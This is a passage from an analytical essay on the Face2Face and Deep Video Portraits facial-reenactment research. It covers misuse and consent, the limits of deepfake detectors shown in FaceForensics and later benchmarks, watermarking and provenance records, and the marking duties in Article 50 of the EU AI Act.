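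The maker of a demonstration can also lose control of how it is used. In September 2020, the American anti-corruption group RepresentUs published a deepfake of Putin speaking about democracy, to show how easily a democracy can collapse. Social media users later shared it as real, in one case with the caption "truth", according to *The Putin 'democracy' video* by EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking service. The fact-checkers compared the voice with a 2013 recording of Putin speaking English and traced the video back to the campaign, which few viewers would take the trouble to do.

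Even people whose job is to check information can be fooled by a fake video. The Ukrainian news outlet ZN.UA posted a fake video of Trump threatening Putin as genuine. EBU Spotlight's *Video of Trump threatening Putin is deepfake* reports that the outlet later apologised to its readers and said it regretted not immediately recognising "such a high-quality fake". Its editors presumably knew that deepfakes existed. Such awareness probably helps people spot crude forgeries and accept corrections more readily, but it is a weak defence against a good fake that arrives as breaking news.

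### Publishing the method and keeping the program

In August 2018, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics announced that the authors had no plans to release the Deep Video Portraits software. They added that any program built for creative uses should mark edited videos with a watermark.

Keeping the program private was a sensible precaution, since a finished tool would have helped people who could not have built one. It did less to stop a skilled team, because the paper by Kim and colleagues gives the size of every layer in the generator, the loss functions, the learning rate and the number of training steps (31,000). The network also builds on "pix2pix", an image-translation method other researchers had already published. The face tracker would have been harder to copy, partly because it used commercial software to find the facial landmarks.

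Publishing this much detail is normal in computer science, because other researchers need it to check and improve the results. But it means that withholding the software probably delayed misuse without offering much lasting protection. The authors could have withheld some of the method too, but they would have lost part of the benefit they claimed for openness, which is that people who understand how a forgery works can build better detectors. They used Face2Face for this purpose themselves when they made training videos for *FaceForensics++*.

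The method needed footage of its target, which protected some people more than others. *Deep Video Portraits* (2018) describes about one minute of video as enough, while *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020), a survey of the field, gives 5 to 10 minutes as typical for the method. Either amount is easy to find for a head of government. A private person may never have appeared in several minutes of steady video against an unchanging background, so the method was a much greater danger to politicians than to most voters.

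### The people in the demonstrations

Those politicians also featured in the demonstrations. The appendix to the Face2Face paper lists six YouTube clips by title and web address. Besides footage of Obama, Trump and Putin, Thies and colleagues used interviews with the actors Daniel Craig and Arnold Schwarzenegger and a lesson by a singing teacher, Ken Taylor. Unlike the volunteers who supplied the movements, the people in these clips had not agreed to take part.

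The team was more careful about copyright in 2018. Kim and colleagues credit the Kremlin for the video of Putin, published under a Creative Commons licence, and the British government for the video of Theresa May, published under its Open Government Licence. The footage of Obama, Ronald Reagan and Elizabeth II was in the public domain.

These terms settle who may copy and edit a recording, but not whether the person in it has agreed to a new performance. Creative Commons licences generally do not affect the filmed person's privacy and personality rights. In Germany, where much of the research took place, those rights can apply to deepfakes. The legal scholar Viktoria Kraetzig said on a podcast by the German digital policy centre ZEVEDI that the general right of personality already covers a good deal, but that people often struggle to enforce it online.

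The choice has a reasonable defence. Politicians are the obvious victims of a forged speech, so a demonstration with an unknown actor would have made the danger less vivid. The researchers also showed openly that the videos were synthetic, and public figures have to put up with more parody and criticism than private people do. This defence is stronger for Putin than for a singing teacher. It is also difficult to reconcile with the stated wish to present the technology "in an approachable and fun way", because a warning about forged speeches needs a different justification from an entertaining trick with a president's face. The researchers could have used consenting actors for most of their tests, as they did for dubbing, and kept the politicians for the warning.

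### What harm followed

It is hard to establish how much harm deepfakes have done. *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), a study for the German parliament, reports that no exact data exist on how widely people use the technology. It also considers it unclear how reliable the few studies that have tried to measure this are.

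Madeira and Albrecht describe pornographic deepfakes as a form of sexual violence, used particularly against women, that may also drive them out of public life. Criminals commit fraud by imitating people and exploiting their reputations, and fakes make it easier to steal an identity or get past an identity check. In politics, forgers try to influence public debate, and even the suspicion of forgery can damage trust in real news, much as Chesney and Citron feared.

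The authors' statements on misuse focus on defamation and fake news and don't mention sexual deepfakes. This may be partly because facial reenactment is poorly suited to putting someone into a pornographic scene. The early Reddit videos were face swaps, and Madeira and Albrecht note that people can now adapt image generators to produce pictures of a particular person. The authors were thinking about what their own systems could do, but they had joined a public debate about synthetic video in general.

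The law has been slow to address this harm. The United States has had a nationwide law on pornographic deepfakes since May 2025. Madeira and Albrecht found that Germany still had no law specifically on deepfakes and that its existing rules left gaps, especially for sexual deepfakes of adults. Many fakes come from abroad, and victims report that authorities are often reluctant to prosecute.

Forged political speech is much closer to what Face2Face and Deep Video Portraits made possible, but a forger in 2025 had easier options. He could lay a synthetic voice over genuine footage in which the speaker's expression happened to fit the words, or use a commercial video generator that works from a written description and needs no source actor. A group called BAZA made the Trump video that fooled ZN.UA. It sells custom deepfakes and, according to EBU Spotlight, produces them with its own AI tools.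 The fake Putin at MIT used a live face mask, a different technique from reenactment.

A search limited to crimes committed with the two original programs would miss any influence the research had through other people's tools. Anyone could borrow from the published papers, and people can seldom tell from a finished fake which research its maker used. The benefits are also hard to trace, since detectors trained on Face2Face videos may have caught forgeries that nobody would connect with the research in Saarbrücken.

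## Whether detection and watermarking can answer misuse

On the project page for Deep Video Portraits, Kim and colleagues predicted that algorithms would still detect altered videos once people no longer could. They argued that detection is generally easier than generation because a detector only has to choose between two answers, and concluded that "it will always be possible to train a highly accurate detector" for any specific forgery method. They added that the discriminator in their own system's conditional GAN is, in some sense, already such a detector.

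### The limit on any detector

The discriminator in Deep Video Portraits is poor evidence that synthetic video can be detected, because training aims to make it correct only half the time, which is no better than chance. It also needs the face-model renderings, which someone checking a video from the internet doesn't have. The evidence therefore has to come from detectors that researchers train separately, once the generator is finished. Kim and colleagues trained some and called them very effective. Their web page shows one working on a sample video but gives no accuracy figures.

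Detection can be the easier task and still fail. If a test contains equal numbers of real and fake videos, no detector can do better than

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Here TV is the total variation distance between real and fake videos. It is half the sum, over all possible videos, of the absolute difference between a video's probability among the real videos and its probability among the fakes. TV is 0 if real and fake videos have the same probabilities and 1 if no video could belong to both groups.

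Suppose a detector could measure only how sharp the teeth look:

| Teeth | Share of real clips | Share of fake clips |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 60% | 20% |
| Slightly blurred | 30% | 30% |
| Very blurred | 10% | 50% |

The differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so TV is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. A detector reaches this accuracy by labelling sharp teeth real and very blurred teeth fake, and guessing in between. If a better generator changed the fake column to 50%, 30% and 20%, TV would fall to 0.1 and the best accuracy to 55%.

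Actual detectors can use much more than teeth, including noise patterns invisible to people, so a fake that fools every viewer may still have a TV close to 1. Longer videos also make detection easier. If a detector were right on 55% of single frames and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 frames would be right about 84% of the time. Errors within one video are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. But no theorem keeps TV high as generators improve, and GAN training aims to reduce it to zero. The paper's "always" is a prediction about future generators, and only experiments can test it.

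### Detectors for known methods

The main early experiments came from Thies, Nießner and colleagues in Munich, Naples and Erlangen, without Theobalt. For *FaceForensics* (2018), Rössler and colleagues collected 1,004 YouTube videos and altered them with Face2Face, producing more than half a million fake frames. Their best detector was XceptionNet, a general image classifier retrained to recognise fakes. Its accuracy was 99.93% on uncompressed images, 98.13% after light compression and 87.81% after strong compression. Over the same range, the accuracy of an older method using hand-designed noise statistics fell from 99.40% to 58.16%.

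Compression matters because social networks compress what people upload. Its effect is also consistent with the formula, since compressing real and fake videos in the same way can never raise the total variation distance (TV) between them and usually lowers it.

*FaceForensics++* (2019) covered four methods on 1,000 videos. Face2Face and NeuralTextures, a later method by Thies and others that uses a neural network to redraw the mouth area, change expressions. FaceSwap and DeepFakes swap faces. In the final published version, Rössler and colleagues trained the detectors on all four methods together and showed images from the same test set to 204 people:

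| Compression | XceptionNet, face only | XceptionNet, whole image | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.26% | 82.01% | 68.69% |
| Light | 95.73% | 74.78% | 66.57% |
| Strong | 81.00% | 70.52% | 58.73% |

Nießner said in the Technical University of Munich's *Spotting fake videos with artificial intelligence* (2019) that the methods used to manipulate video can also detect fakes. The gap between the first two columns supports this argument. The researchers used the face tracker from Face2Face to cut out the face, and this raised accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points.

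But the same research can help forgers. *FaceForensics* included a second set of videos for training networks to make forgeries more realistic, and its authors expected the data to lead to better ways of evading detection as well as better detectors.

For a harder test, *FaceForensics++* used 1,000 new video frames that the researchers had picked as challenging, with unknown compression and resizing. XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 70.1%. The detector still caught between 81% and 96% of the fakes, depending on the manipulation method, but it labelled nearly half of the genuine images fake. One reason was a rule that counted an image as fake whenever the face tracker failed. A detector with this many false alarms would help a politician disown a real recording.

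Theobalt's group published its own forensic study a year later, *VideoForensicsHQ* (Fox, Liu and colleagues, 2020), with Theobalt and Hyeongwoo Kim among the co-authors. They suspected that existing detectors did well mainly because the fakes in their tests had visible faults. They used an adapted version of Deep Video Portraits to make fakes with as few of these faults as possible. Each person's face followed that same person's movements from other footage, because transfers between different people caused more glitches. Viewers mistook 65.8% of these fakes for real videos, compared with 14.3% of the NeuralTextures fakes.

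XceptionNet, which scored 99.23% on FaceForensics++ in this study, scored only 88.59% on the new fakes, even after training on examples of them. Fox and colleagues then built a detector that subtracts a blurred copy of each frame from the original, leaving mostly fine detail and noise. It scored 99.45%. This result is the best evidence for the 2018 claim, because the fakes came from the system the claim was about and fooled most viewers. But Fox and colleagues had trained the detector on many examples of the method.

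### Methods the detector has not seen

Fox and colleagues also tested detectors on manipulation methods that were missing from their training data. Nine detectors trained on Face2Face and DeepFakes all scored between 50% and 59% on FaceSwap. Results were much better when detectors trained on FaceSwap and NeuralTextures were tested on Face2Face, where the best detector reached 99.46% accuracy and XceptionNet reached 82.25%. A detector can therefore work on a new method, but it is hard to know in advance when it will.

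In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), Le, Tariq and colleagues trained a detector on uncompressed images from five face-manipulation methods. It was 98% accurate on similar images but only 52.6% accurate on Celeb-DF, a separate collection of face swaps. Light compression alone reduced its accuracy to about 61%, although XceptionNet had performed well under the same compression after training on compressed video.

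Le and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, choosing the changes that would mislead the detector most, and its accuracy dropped to 0.2%. The attack required full access to the detector's internal workings. A company can keep those secret, but researchers who publish a detector so that others can check it usually can't.

The claim therefore depends largely on the word "specific". Someone who comes across a suspicious video seldom knows which program made it, how many times it has been compressed, or whether its maker tested it against detectors first. In a March 2021 press release announcing Thies's appointment as a research group leader, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems called detection a game of cat and mouse and predicted that deepfakes would soon become increasingly difficult to recognise.

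### Tests on fakes from the internet

Newer tests use fakes that people encountered online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes its material from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. It includes 45 hours of video, along with images and audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Many items were there because someone had found them hard to judge, so the test is probably harder than a random sample of online video.

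The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Three freely available video detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on the datasets their makers had used, but only 0.50, 0.51 and 0.63 on the internet videos. The best commercial video detector had an AUC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 78%. Much of the problem was outdated training data, since the best free detector reached 75% accuracy after further training on part of the new collection.

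Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, based on how often their own labellers agreed. Besides studying the picture, the labellers searched for the original footage, read fact-checks and judged whether the source was trustworthy. A detector's maximum accuracy depends on the evidence it is given, and a detector given only pixels has less evidence than the labellers had.

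Political fakes are the closest match to what people feared from Face2Face. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 173 videos and 232 images that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, each independently confirmed as real or fake. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of 0.74 on the videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but also struggled with video.

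The detector company BitMind reports that its detector got slightly better results than the commercial systems of 2024 did. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) gives the detector's AUC on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos as 0.82, and reports that it catches only 24% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos.

That would make the detector hard to use for automatic screening. Suppose a website receives a million videos and 1% are fake. The detector would catch about 2,400 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine videos, so roughly four out of five warnings would be false. By 2019 the AI Foundation, which helped fund FaceForensics++, had built a browser plugin to scan whatever images and videos a user came across, and a tool like that has the same problem. A detector is more useful to a fact-checker who already has reason to doubt a particular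 clip.

BitMind responds by continually retraining its detector. It runs a competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others try to detect them. On a fixed set of videos from recent generators, the detector's AUC rose from 0.864 in the November 2025 version to 0.936 in the April 2026 version. The later version had trained on fakes from the same generators, though not on the test videos. This supports the authors' claim in the narrow sense that detectors improve once they have examples of a method. It also means that detectors lag behind a new generator until they have examples of its output.

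### Fully generated video

The newest generators produce a whole scene from a written description or a single image, rather than altering existing footage. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven of them to make 2,420 silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, then tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a newer collection of manipulated faces, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on the generated clips. This result is weak evidence of how well they would detect facial reenactment, but it shows how much the threat has changed since Thies, Nießner and colleagues built FaceForensics++.

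People did no better, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. The authors had predicted in 2018 that algorithms would detect fakes that people could not, but most of the detectors also failed on these clips.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found much the same with 16,056 generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The average AUC of seven conventional detectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. The team also tested AI models that process both video and text, which other researchers had trained to spot generated video. These models caught 46.0% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after the team simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media.

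Neither study collected its fakes from the internet, and both tested detectors without first training them on the new generators. Some companies may have better detectors that neither study tested. But a newsroom or a voter can only use the detectors that exist when a fake appears, and those may not yet be able to detect fakes from the latest generator.

### Watermarks and provenance records

If detectors can't reliably find the traces that a generator leaves by accident, its makers can add a watermark on purpose. Kim and colleagues wanted edited videos to carry a watermark that would also record which parts had changed. They wrote that "no creative user of such techniques would object to such watermarking".

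An invisible watermark can be simple. Software could brighten half the pixels in a frame by one step on the 0–255 scale and darken the other half by one step, following a secret random pattern. To detect the mark, a program subtracts the frame's average brightness from every pixel, then adds up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts those that should be darker. In an unmarked frame, the total differs from zero only by chance. In a marked frame of 256×256 pixels, the watermark adds one to the total for each pixel, or 65,536. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps within the frame, chance alone produces totals of around 50 × √65,536 = 12,800, so the program can clearly detect a mark that viewers can't see.

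If a watermark is a pattern of small changes to pixels, cropping or resizing the frame can move the pixels out of line with the pattern, and strong compression can erase the changes. Practical watermarks use sturdier signals, but a forger can still try to damage them. A forger might also copy a watermark onto a genuine video to make it look fake.

A provenance record describes where a file came from and how someone edited it. The camera or editing program attaches the record and adds a digital signature, so anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. The signature is very hard to forge, but a screen recording won't carry the record, and some websites discard it. A valid signature also can't show that the scene was genuine, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen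 playing a fake video.

The authors were probably right that most film-makers would accept an invisible watermark, although a studio might not want the public to know exactly which shots it had altered. But forgers would object, and they can choose other software. Three of the seven generators in the *DF26* study are open models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Anyone who does that controls every step and can leave out the watermark. The other four are commercial systems that the researchers used through a paid platform. The clips from these systems had no visible marks, and the study did not check for invisible ones.

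Marking can backfire if people take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. Lin and colleagues warn that platforms using Content Credentials could falsely reassure users about unmarked content. Provenance records are more promising for proving that a video is genuine, which is close to the "proof of origin" the authors wanted. A broadcaster can sign its own footage, and viewers can then distrust unsigned clips attributed to it. A witness filming on an ordinary phone gets this protection only if the phone signs its videos too.

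### The EU marking duty

The European Union has turned part of the authors' proposal into law. Article 50 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic images, video, audio or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the material are exempt, but software that gives an actor new lip movements would have difficulty qualifying for this exemption.

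Those who use an AI system to make a deepfake have a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they only have to do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a dubbed film would probably need no more than a notice. The duty doesn't cover purely personal, non-professional use. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

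The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, which would have covered Deep Video Portraits as it was used in 2018. It does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, so a provider that releases an open model in the EU must build in marking. A user who downloads the model may be able to remove that marking.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks if their systems were already on the market before August 2026. The proposal kept the August 2026 date for newer systems and for the duty to disclose deepfakes. The deadline for the older systems depends on the final wording of the amendment.
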